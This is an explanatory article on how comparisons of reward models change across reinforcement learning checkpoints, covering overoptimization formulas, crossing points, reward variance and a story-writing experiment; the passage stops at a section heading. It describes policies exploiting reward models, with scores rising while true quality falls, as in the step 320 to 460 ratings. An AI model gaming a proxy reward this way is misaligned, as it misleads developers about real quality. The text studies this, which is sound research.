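# How comparisons of reward models vary across reinforcement learning checkpoints

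## What is compared when two reward models are tested during training

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rely on reward models for tasks that have no exact test of quality, such as writing a short story or giving advice, because people cannot grade the tens of thousands of answers that even a small training run produces.

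The score is an imperfect stand-in for the judgment that developers care about. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against such stand-ins and used a separate model's scores as the true measure of quality in their experiment. Quality first rose and later fell as training went on, an effect they called overoptimization.

A developer with two reward models wants to know which one trains the better language model, and the answer can depend on when during training the developer compares them. One reward model may appear better after 200 steps and worse after 400. This can happen because the true order changed between those steps, or because the measurements were too coarse to establish an order at either point.

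### One training run, step by step

The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

A reward model is usually trained on human or automatic preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the model learns to output a single number r for each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Other reward models output a verdict in words, or a probability that an answer is correct.

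*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses the verdict kind of reward model to train policies that write short stories. At each step, the training program draws 192 prompts and the policy writes two stories for each. The reward model compares each pair twice, once in each order, and picks the better story each time. The program discards pairs on which the two verdicts cancel. Online DPO (direct preference optimization) then updates the policy to raise the probability of the preferred story relative to the other. Every 10 steps the policy writes stories for a fixed set of validation prompts, and every 50 steps the program saves the policy's weights. A run of about 460 steps usually produces 47 sets of validation stories to evaluate, including one from before training.

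A run is one complete pass through such a loop, from a given starting policy and with a given random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). A checkpoint is the state of the policy at one recorded step of a run, whether or not anyone kept its weights. If the weights are gone, a researcher can still have the stored stories judged again but cannot generate new ones from the same policy.

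Researchers can track how far training has gone by the number of steps or by the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting policy. They estimate it by sampling answers from the current policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. The result is zero before training. At 6.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, the policy's typical answers are about a thousand times as probable as they were at the start. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, KL divergence rose throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty on it.

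Finally, the comparison needs a reference evaluator, separate from the reward model, to judge the policy. This can be a crowd of people, an answer key, or a "gold" model that stands in for people. Gao and colleagues chose a gold model because they needed many measurements of small differences, which would have required a very large number of human labels. But a result holds only relative to the evaluator used. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues agreed with 79% of held-out preferences inferred from Reddit votes. When they tested a different model on 80 pairs of stories from two groups of policies that the gold model had ranked clearly, it agreed with the gold model on 42 pairs, close to chance.

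### Static accuracy, outcomes and scoring

"Comparing reward models" can refer to three different measurements.

Static accuracy is how often a reward model picks the better answer on a fixed test set, with no policy involved. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing on those yields 25%. Building the test set takes most of the work. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 16,038 pairs with human votes and another 81,760 answers with correctness labels. Once a test set exists, testing another reward model takes one scoring pass, so Malik and colleagues could evaluate more than 100.

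An outcome comparison trains one policy per reward model, with everything else held equal, and then has the reference evaluator compare the policies. This answers the developer's question directly. Frick and colleagues call it the ultimate test of a reward model, but "prohibitively expensive". They trained nine policies, one per reward model, and deployed them on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes over six days. Even with that many votes, the order of the four lowest-rated policies remained uncertain, because their ratings were within four points of one another and had 95% intervals of about ten points either side.

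Testing reward models during training also takes a lot of computing time. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report 340 seconds per step for a small policy (1.7 billion parameters), using one graphics processor for the policy and another for the reward model. Their 100-step run therefore took about nine and a half hours, or 19 processor-hours. Comparing two reward models with three runs each would take six times as long at the same speed, before any evaluation.

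In a scoring comparison, both reward models score the same answers, drawn from successive checkpoints, to see which agrees better with the reference evaluator. Using successive checkpoints matters because, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues, a reward model that fits human judgment as well as it can on an early policy's answers need not be the best fit once the policy has changed, even with unlimited training data. The comparison requires stored answers from at least one run and reference labels for them, which cost almost nothing with an answer key but are expensive to collect from people. Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward model took 146 seconds to score 256 answers, so scoring 256 answers from each of ten checkpoints would take it about 24 minutes.

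Two reward models need to be compared on the same answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked two reward models against an answer key throughout training and found that one ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one with probability 0.956, the other with 0.943. However, each figure apparently comes from the reward model's own run, and the two policies wrote different answers, so part of the gap could come from one policy writing answers that were easier to rank. Using shared answers removes that problem, but if they come from a policy trained with reward model A, they may never include the peculiar answers that a policy would have learned to write to score well with reward model B.

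Success on one of these measurements does not guarantee success on the others. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict had higher static accuracy at every size, yet the ones that answered at once trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Malik and colleagues found that some of the top scorers on their benchmark often failed to improve a policy built on a different base model from their own. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer one reason in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrongly scoring an answer has a negligible effect on training if the policy hardly ever gives that answer, although a fixed test set counts the error as much as any other.

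### The true difference and the measured one

Let q_A(t) be the true quality, at step t, of a policy trained with reward model A. It is the score the reference evaluator would give on average over unlimited prompts, sampled answers and repeated runs. Let q_B(t) be the same for reward model B. The true difference is

D(t) = q_A(t) − q_B(t),

which is positive where A is better and negative where B is better. In a scoring comparison the same letters stand for each reward model's agreement with the reference evaluator on answers from step t. Nobody observes D(t) itself. What a study reports is

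measured difference at step t = D(t) + noise.

The measured sign can therefore change between two checkpoints either because D(t) passed through zero, which is a crossing, or because D(t) kept its sign and noise gave one of the measurements the wrong sign. Noise can also hide a real crossing.

For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor built two reward models from the same 27-billion-parameter language model, differing in how they extract a probability from it, and trained one policy with each. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first policy trailed the second by 0.9 points at step 50 (73.9% to 74.8%) and led by 1.3 points at step 100 (76.8% to 75.5%). But a second evaluation of the first policy's step-50 checkpoint gave 74.85%, enough to erase the early deficit, and the 95% interval for its lead at step 100 ran from −0.5 to +3.1 points. The results are compatible with a real reversal,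 with a small constant lead for either reward model, and with no difference, so Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which reward model trains the better policy.

Three kinds of noise enter such a measurement:

- Evaluation noise is variation in a checkpoint's score from which prompts were used, which answers the policy happened to sample and how the evaluator judged them; a student who sits two versions of the same exam gets two marks without having learned anything in between.
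- Checkpoint noise is short-term variation in true quality between neighbouring checkpoints of one run, around its trend, as a runner who is getting fitter month by month still has a slow Wednesday after a fast Tuesday.
- Run-to-run noise is variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, much as two loaves from one recipe and one oven come out different.

Evaluating one checkpoint again reduces only the evaluation noise. It does not show whether the neighbouring checkpoint was better, or whether another seed would have produced a different policy. No kind of repetition corrects a biased reference evaluator, because if the gold model favours a certain style of story, that preference is part of q_A(t) and q_B(t) as defined here.

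### What "better" can mean

Even without noise, which reward model is better depends on the point or stretch of training at which they are compared. The table gives invented values of true quality, measured as the percentage of problems solved, for two runs, along with the KL divergence each policy has reached.

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality with A, q_A(t) | 58 | 64 | 66 | 60 | 52 |
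| KL divergence with A | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Quality with B, q_B(t) | 54 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 64 |
| KL divergence with B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

Whether reward model A or B comes out ahead depends on how their policies are compared. A leads by six points at step 200 but trails by three at step 400. A has the higher peak quality, 66 to 64, but B has the higher final quality, 64 to 52. On average quality, A leads over the first three checkpoints (62.7 to 57.7), B leads over the last three (62.7 to 59.3), and they tie at 60 over all five. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence can reverse the result found at equal steps. A's policy reaches a KL divergence of 6 at step 100, with a quality of 58, and B's reaches it at step 300, with a quality of 61. B therefore leads at that divergence, even though A leads at both step 100 and step 300.

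The right meaning depends on what the developer will do. A fixed step suits a developer with a fixed computing budget. The peak suits one who evaluates often and keeps the best checkpoint, while the end suits one who lets training run and uses the final checkpoint. An average over a stretch of training suits a developer who does not know exactly where training will stop.

Published comparisons of reward models evaluate different checkpoints of the trained policies, which makes their rankings hard to compare. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy, while Frick and colleagues judged the finished policies. Raychev and colleagues report both the peak and the average of each run's five best checkpoints, using Elo ratings, which are scores fitted to pairwise wins and losses. Within one fit, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons,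 but ratings from separate fits have no common scale. In one of their comparisons, a reward model trained for the task produced a policy that peaked at 802.8, compared with 542.3 for the policy produced by its untrained counterpart. The first policy led at step 450 but was behind at step 460. A measured peak also tends to overstate a policy's quality, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one that noise raised.

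Comparing reward models at equal KL divergence removes differences in speed. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty while keeping the reward model the same, and found that true quality depended only on the divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Two runs with different penalties would therefore differ in quality at equal steps but match at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization algorithms, because some need much less of it to reach a given quality. Picking the best of n sampled answers, for example, needs far less than reinforcement learning. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing quality. Equal KL divergence is therefore a fair basis for comparing two reward models only if both policies trained with the same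 algorithm and the study recorded the divergence properly. The values that Raychev and colleagues recovered from their old analysis files were partly smoothed, and some were negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, so they declined to draw a quantitative comparison from them.

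## Theory: why the true order of two reward models can change as the policy trains

The policy's quality follows a simple curve as KL divergence grows. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and one formula fitted the policy's quality for every reward model size. If two reward models have different curves, the formula gives the KL divergence at which their true order reverses, if it does.

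### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization happens because some answers that the reward model scores highly deserve a low score. Gao and colleagues give an example from best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers but a sentence about tornadoes out of 100. The reward model's score for its choice rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic (this one had recovered by 30,000 answers), but their averages over many prompts rise and fall smoothly.

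For reinforcement learning, the averages fit

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the quality gained since the start of training and d is the square root of the KL divergence. One unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of d when d = 1, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks: each doubling of d lowers R/d by about 0.69β. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, so quality peaks where

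ln d = α/β − 1,

at a height of β·exp(α/β − 1), and falls from there on.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different faults in a reward model. Random error in its scores lowers α, because some of the training goes toward answers that scored well by chance. A high β reflects failures on answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

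Gao and colleagues chose the formula by testing several candidates against the data, without deriving it. They say it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

### Where two curves cross

Setting R_A(d) = R_B(d) and dividing by d gives α_A − β_A ln d = α_B − β_B ln d. The curves therefore cross at d*, where

ln d* = (α_A − α_B) / (β_A − β_B).

The order changes beyond d = 1 only if the reward model with the higher α also has the higher β, meaning it is better on ordinary answers and worse on unusual ones. A reward model with a higher α and a lower β ranks higher at every d above 1.

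The next table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1.0 and β = 0.30 for reward model A and α = 0.8 and β = 0.20 for reward model B.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Quality with A | Quality with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.34 | 2.09 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.09 | 3.39 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 | 3.88 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 | 4.02 |

A leads until d = 7.4, and B leads afterwards. A peaks at 3.1, near d = 10, and B peaks at 4.0, near d = 20. The order changes before either peak, while both policies are still improving, so a developer looking only at A's curve would see no sign of the change.

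The crossing point is very sensitive to the coefficients. If the difference in β were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the curves would cross at a KL divergence of 28, and if it were 0.08, they would cross at 148. Coefficients fitted to the early part of two runs may therefore be enough to tell that the curves are likely to cross, but not where.

Retraining the reward models during the run would postpone the crossing. Gao and colleagues considered, but did not test, retraining a reward model on fresh labels at k equal stages of the run. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances covered in each stage add up to d, quality becomes d(α − β ln(d/k)). The crossing then comes at k times the original distance, so four stages would move it from 7.4 to about 30 in the example.

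### What the fitted coefficients imply for size

Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as size increased. With equal α the formula gives ln d* = 0, so the curves cross at d = 1, a KL divergence of one nat. Beyond that, the larger reward model leads by (β_small − β_large)·d ln d, which grows with d. The fitted coefficients therefore do not support the expectation that a small reward model leads early and a large one late.

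Even the crossing at one nat is probably an artefact, because it lies in the region where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) or with a power of d. In both versions, the curves for two reward models with equal α meet only at d = 0. They rejected the ln(1 + d) version because it extrapolated much worse, and the power version because it needed an extra coefficient.

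Reward models that differ in something other than size might still change order as the policy trains. In the same experiments, more training data improved quality and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not vary with the amount of data in any clean pattern. Gao and colleagues did not fit curves to pairs of reward models that differed in the kind of data or the form of the verdict.

### Later work on the curve

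In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. They trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using methods such as offline DPO that learn directly from a fixed set of preferences. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula.

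Two formulas that fit the observed checkpoints equally well can predict different future crossings. Under a quadratic of the form d(α − βd), which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, two curves cross at d* = (α_A − α_B)/(β_A − β_B), rather than at the exponential of that ratio.

Gao and colleagues had left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit for it. They assume that the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL divergence K, guided by M comparisons, can then gain at most

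σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts because two things restrict the policy. Moving K nats from the starting policy is worth about as much as choosing the best of e^K random answers, and the expected best of m normal draws is roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the average. The data impose their own limit, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest.

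For two reward models that differ only in the amount of data, this result implies that their upper limits on quality separate but do not cross. The limits are the same until K approaches ln(pM) for the model with less data. That model's limit then stops rising, while the other's continues to rise. The actual quality curves could still cross below these limits, and the result does not cover the decline in quality after the peak.

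Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found that peak quality grew in line with √(ln M), though ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward models. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the same sampled answers instead of training policies. With their maximum of 8,192 answers, best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats.

### Equal steps against equal KL divergence

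After the same number of training steps, quality also depends on how fast each policy moves along its curve. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose d in the invented example grows by 0.025 per step with reward model A and by 0.010 with reward model B.

At step 400, A's policy is at d = 10 and B's is at d = 4, and A leads by 3.09 to 2.09. At d = 10, B would lead by 3.39 to 3.09. A's lead of 1.00 is the 1.30 that B would gain by moving from d = 4 to d = 10, minus the 0.30 by which A's curve is below B's at d = 10. The lead comes entirely from A's policy moving faster, and a developer who can train with B for 1,000 steps gets the better policy.

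When the policies are compared at equal steps, the curves cross at about step 630, where A's policy is at d = 15.8 and already declining and B's is at d = 6.3. When they are compared at equal d, the curves cross at d = 7.4, which A's policy passes at step 296 and B's at step 739.

A difference in speed can also produce a crossing on its own. If both reward models have the same curve but one policy moves s times as fast, their qualities are equal when the slower policy reaches

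ln d = α/β − (s ln s)/(s − 1).

With B's coefficients for both and s = 2.5, this happens at about step 1,190, well after the faster policy peaked at step 803. The faster policy climbs and declines sooner, so it leads at first and later falls behind. If the curve levelled off without declining, the lead would shrink but never reverse. The two would tie throughout if compared at equal KL divergence.

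So even if noise played no part, a change in which reward model leads at equal steps, like the one Raychev and colleagues measured between steps 450 and 460, would not show that one model is more robust than the other.

### Reward variance and learning speed

How fast a policy learns depends partly on how far apart the reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's answers to a given prompt. Equivalently, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers.

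Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If a policy gives two answers equally often, a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0, but its reward variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.25. Multiplying all scores by a constant also changes the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on training time. Let γ be any desired increase in expected quality on a prompt. The time needed to reach it is at least

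C · (average reward variance for the starting policy)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts. C depends on γ, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. In the two-answer example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller with the narrow scores, so the lower limit is about 14 times as high, other things being equal.

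The theorem assumes that scores lie between −1 and 1 and that the policy turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, but real training estimates the gradient from samples.

Policy-gradient training makes an answer more likely to the extent that its score is above the policy's average. If all the likely answers score close to the average, the gradient is close to zero. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also prove that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, which prevents this.

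Two further theorems use a simpler "tabular" policy, which has one adjustable number for each possible answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise quality, and another that misorders nearly all pairs but raises it quickly. The inaccurate one works by scoring one good answer far above all the others. The theorems prove only that such extreme cases exist, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not slow in general.

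The other theorem shows that the order of two reward models can differ between starting policies of the same quality. Suppose y and y′ are both good answers, but one reward model gives a high score only to y and the other only to y′. A starting policy that already gives y fairly often, but almost never y′, improves quickly with the first reward model and extremely slowly with the second. The ranking reverses for a starting policy that gives y′ fairly often but almost never y.

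Small-scale experiments are consistent with the theory. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's own answers and other models' answers, using a larger reward model as the reference evaluator. They made a sixth by compressing the reference evaluator's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. They then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy in three separate runs of six passes through the prompts. The perfectly accurate reward model raised quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's answers. But these correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but raise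 quality slowly, so they provide little evidence about how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

These theorems are about the time needed to reach a given gain, so by themselves they predict a difference in speed but not whether a slow reward model ever overtakes a fast one. Overtaking requires something more, such as an earlier peak for the fast reward model.

Some evidence supports this. During the first two passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy more than training directly on the reference evaluator's scores. With longer training, quality under the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also usually reached a given quality at a lower KL divergence. This resembles the invented example, where A leads at equal steps and B leads at equal KL divergence.

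Razin and colleagues report that reward models trained only on other models' answers worked poorly for training policies and tended to produce policies whose scores rose while their quality fell. This was a plausible case for a crossing, but it did not behave that way. The reward model of this type was less accurate on the starting policy's answers than the one trained only on those answers (58.7% to 66.0%) but more accurate on other models' answers (76.2% to 63.0%), so it might have started slowly and held up better as the policy moved away.

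### A later checkpoint as a new starting policy

If different starting policies suit different reward models, different checkpoints of one run may too. This is an inference from the work of Razin and colleagues, not one of their results. In their idealized training, each update depends only on the current policy and the reward model, so continuing from step 400 is the same as starting a new run from the step-400 policy. In practice the two can differ, because a KL penalty is still measured against the original policy and most training programs carry over averages of past gradients.

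An invented example shows how the order could change. A prompt has bad, medium and excellent answers, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.9 and 1, and reward model B scores them 0, 0.1 and 1. Both models rank every pair of answers correctly.

- Early in training, the policy gives 50% bad, 49% medium and 1% excellent answers. Reward variance is 0.20 for A and 0.01 for B.
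- Later, it gives 1% bad, 69% medium and 30% excellent answers. Reward variance is 0.01 for A and 0.17 for B.

A works well for training a weak policy to avoid bad answers, and B for training a competent one to prefer excellent answers. Suppose a tabular policy starts from the early mixture and follows the exact gradient. With A, it soon gives medium answers almost every time, then nearly stalls at a quality of about 0.5. With B, it improves more slowly at first but reaches excellent answers much sooner, so the two quality curves cross. Neither policy overoptimizes, and given enough time A's policy would also reach excellent answers. Quality curves can therefore cross without either one declining, provided that one reward model improves the policy faster early in training and the other does so later.

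Errors can come to matter more in the same way. The wrong scores that Shang and colleagues proved nearly harmless on rare answers can matter a great deal once training makes those answers common.

The direct evidence comes from different base models, not successive checkpoints. Razin and colleagues trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, and which reward model gave the highest quality depended on the starting policy. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most but did not give the highest quality, because it was inaccurate. These starting policies differ from each other far more than two checkpoints of one run do, so the experiment shows that the order can depend on the policy, but not that a few hundred steps of training are enough to change it.

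### Why equal accuracy can go with different overoptimization

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out when accuracy would be enough to predict overoptimization. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_z. When training raises the reward model's score by one point, true quality then rises on average by

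λ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_z²).

Accuracy on random pairs depends on the same two quantities. Wen and colleagues computed it numerically, but their integral has the exact solution accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ_z/σ_q)/π. If the noise (σ_z) is as large as the variation in quality (σ_q), accuracy is 75% and half of each gain in score is real.

Under these assumptions, reward models with equal accuracy have equal λ. When quality is plotted against score, each reward model's line is straight and never slopes downward, and lines for different accuracies meet only at the start. Random error of this kind can make one reward model worse than another throughout training, but it cannot make quality peak and then decline. Gao and colleagues had used the same reasoning to conclude that the declines they observed must have had another cause.

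To test the relationship, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model as the reference evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the quality gained by optimizing for the reward model by the quality gained by optimizing for the reference evaluator. The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

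Pairs with similar accuracy could have quite different curves. As best-of-n sampling moved further from the starting policy, quality hardly declined when the reference evaluator was the reward model with no reversed labels, but fell noticeably with nearly every reward model when the evaluator was the one with 15% of labels reversed. Noise that is independent of quality cannot account for this difference, and Wen and colleagues suggest that more complex failures were involved.

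It also matters which answers a reward model gets wrong. Wen and colleagues built test sets from pairs of answers that the reference evaluator had ranked differently. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted the outcome of best-of-n sampling, while accuracy on pairs of top and middling answers best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to reinforcement learning changing the policy more, so that more of its answers are near the top.

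If the same shift happens within a single run, it could cause a crossing at equal KL divergence as well as at equal steps. A reward model that separates poor answers from middling ones would lead early, and one that separates middling answers from top ones would lead late, even if their overall accuracy were the same. This too is an inference, because Wen and colleagues compared two optimization methods rather than two stages of training. Scoring answers from successive checkpoints with both reward models would test it directly.

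## Policies trained under rival reward models and followed through training

An outcome comparison can reveal a crossing if the reference evaluator judges both policies at many checkpoints instead of one. The story-writing runs of Raychev and colleagues have about 47 checkpoints each, and in one comparison the order of the two policies reversed within ten steps. They trained only one policy per setting, so how much their results would vary between runs is unknown. Other researchers, working with image generators and simulated robots, repeated the evaluation or the training, which gives some idea of that variation.

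### The story-writing experiment

All the models in the main experiment came from Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models made by Alibaba. Raychev and colleagues trained the gold model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. The two stories in each pair answered the same prompt, and the one with more votes was treated as better. The researchers then used the gold model to label another 21,827 pairs and trained the reward models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. A reward model that copied the gold model perfectly would therefore have a static accuracy of 100%.

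A direct reward model outputs its verdict immediately, while a reasoning reward model first writes an analysis of the two stories. The direct models were trained to copy the gold model's verdicts. The reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, writing eight analyses of each pair and being rewarded for those that ended in the gold model's verdict. This raised the static accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.0% to 83.2%. Because the two kinds differ in training method as well as format, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on a reward model's quality.

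The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their Elo ratings came from the gold model's comparisons of the stories the policies wrote for 1,000 validation prompts.

### A reversal between steps 450 and 460

One part of the study trained four 4-billion-parameter policies, each with a different reward model of the same size. Two reward models were direct and two were reasoning. One of each kind had been trained on the gold model's labels, and the other was an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model given only a prompt asking for a verdict. The policies trained with the two reasoning reward models swapped ranks near the end of training.

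| Gold Elo of the policy | Step 450 | Step 460 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning reward model | 577.1 | 501.5 | −75.6 |
| Off-the-shelf reasoning reward model | 414.3 | 542.3 | +128.0 |
| Lead of the trained reward model | +162.8 | −40.8 | −203.6 |

A 163-point lead corresponds to winning 72% of comparisons, and a 41-point deficit to winning 44%. Raychev and colleagues do not claim that the reversal is statistically significant.

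The changes over these ten steps are large compared with the trend. The policy of the trained reward model lost an average of about 22 points per ten steps between its peak of 802.8 at step 320 and the end of the run, but its last drop was more than three times that. The other policy gained 128 points from the previous checkpoint to reach its highest rating of the run at step 460. Changes this large suggest that noise affected at least one of the four ratings.

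This pair has no published confidence interval, but Raychev and colleagues reported one for a similar gap, between the peaks of a direct and a reasoning reward model of the same size. Their 95% interval extended about 100 points either side of the estimate. If the ratings here are about as uncertain, the lead at step 450 was probably above zero, but the deficit at step 460 could easily be zero.

A real crossing is still plausible. Between steps 320 and 460, the trained reward model's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 502. This pattern is consistent with overoptimization, and a policy that keeps declining will eventually fall behind one that holds steady or improves. The ratings do not show whether this had happened by step 460.

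Using the gold model to compare the two step-460 policies directly on all 1,000 prompts would show whether evaluation noise produced the deficit. The measured win rate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true one, which is enough to tell 44% from 50%. The program saved weights only every 50 steps, so the step-450 policies could generate new stories, but the step-460 ones probably could not.

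The run with the trained reward model stopped at step 460, so there are no later checkpoints to show whether its policy would have recovered. If both runs continued to step 510 and the off-the-shelf reward model led at every later evaluation, a brief dip from checkpoint noise would no longer be a good explanation for the change in lead. That result would still apply only to this pair of runs. Repeating both with new seeds would show whether the trained reward model usually loses its lead, and roughly when.

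The two direct reward models gave a much clearer result. The policy that used the trained reward model led at every matched checkpoint and peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the other policy. The choice of checkpoint affected only the size of the lead.

### Direct against reasoning reward models

Raychev and colleagues also compared direct and reasoning reward models in eight settings, each with a different combination of policy and reward model sizes. They fitted Elo ratings for all 16 policies together. In the table, a positive gap means the direct reward model produced the better policy. The top-five gap compares the average ratings of each run's five best checkpoints, and brackets show 95% intervals.

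| Reward model size | Policy size | Peak gap | Top-five gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.6B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 0.6B | 4B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 (−2 to 65) |
| 8B | 4B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 (93 to 189) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 (133 to 214) |
| 14B | 4B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 (134 to 257) |
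| 4B | 8B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 (189 to 343) |

The direct reward model led in seven of the eight settings by either measure, and in five of them the interval was entirely above zero. The average gap was 126 points at the peak and 107 over the top five.

Raychev and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the gold model's stored verdicts 200 times, refitting the ratings and picking the best checkpoints again each time. The intervals include some of the evaluation noise, but not the variation from using new stories or retraining the policies. They also treat verdicts on the same prompt as independent, which probably makes them too narrow. Because the study used the gold model's ratings to pick the best checkpoints, the peak ratings are biased upward, as any maximum of noisy scores is.

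Agreement across settings partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs, because a lucky seed in one run would not affect the others. But four of the eight settings used 4-billion-parameter reward models. If the direct model of that size happened to turn out well, or the reasoning one badly, that one chance result would affect all four settings.

The gap depends heavily on when the policies are compared. From its peak to the end of the run, the average policy lost 60 points with a direct reward model and 130 with a reasoning one. This widened the average gap from 126 points at the peak to about 196 at the final checkpoint, which raised the win rate of the policies trained with direct reward models from 67% to 76%. A developer who keeps the last checkpoint has more reason to choose a direct reward model than one who keeps the best.

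Peaks can also come from very different stages of training. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy trained with the direct reward model peaked at step 450. The 302-point gap in the last row of the table is therefore between a policy after roughly 130 steps and one after 450, so a developer who can train for only 130 steps cannot use it to choose a reward model. Raychev and colleagues note that their full curves contain early gains and late reversals that disappear when each run is reduced to its best checkpoint.

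The early peak could mean that the largest policy found the reasoning reward model's weaknesses sooner, or that it moved faster along a similar curve. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence might distinguish between these explanations, but the surviving KL records are too unreliable for that.

Other runs may not have reached their peaks. The six top-rated configurations all had their highest ratings between steps 420 and 460. Both policies trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models were rated highest at step 460, so the 41-point gap between them may separate two policies that were still improving.

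### How far the ranking depends on the gold model

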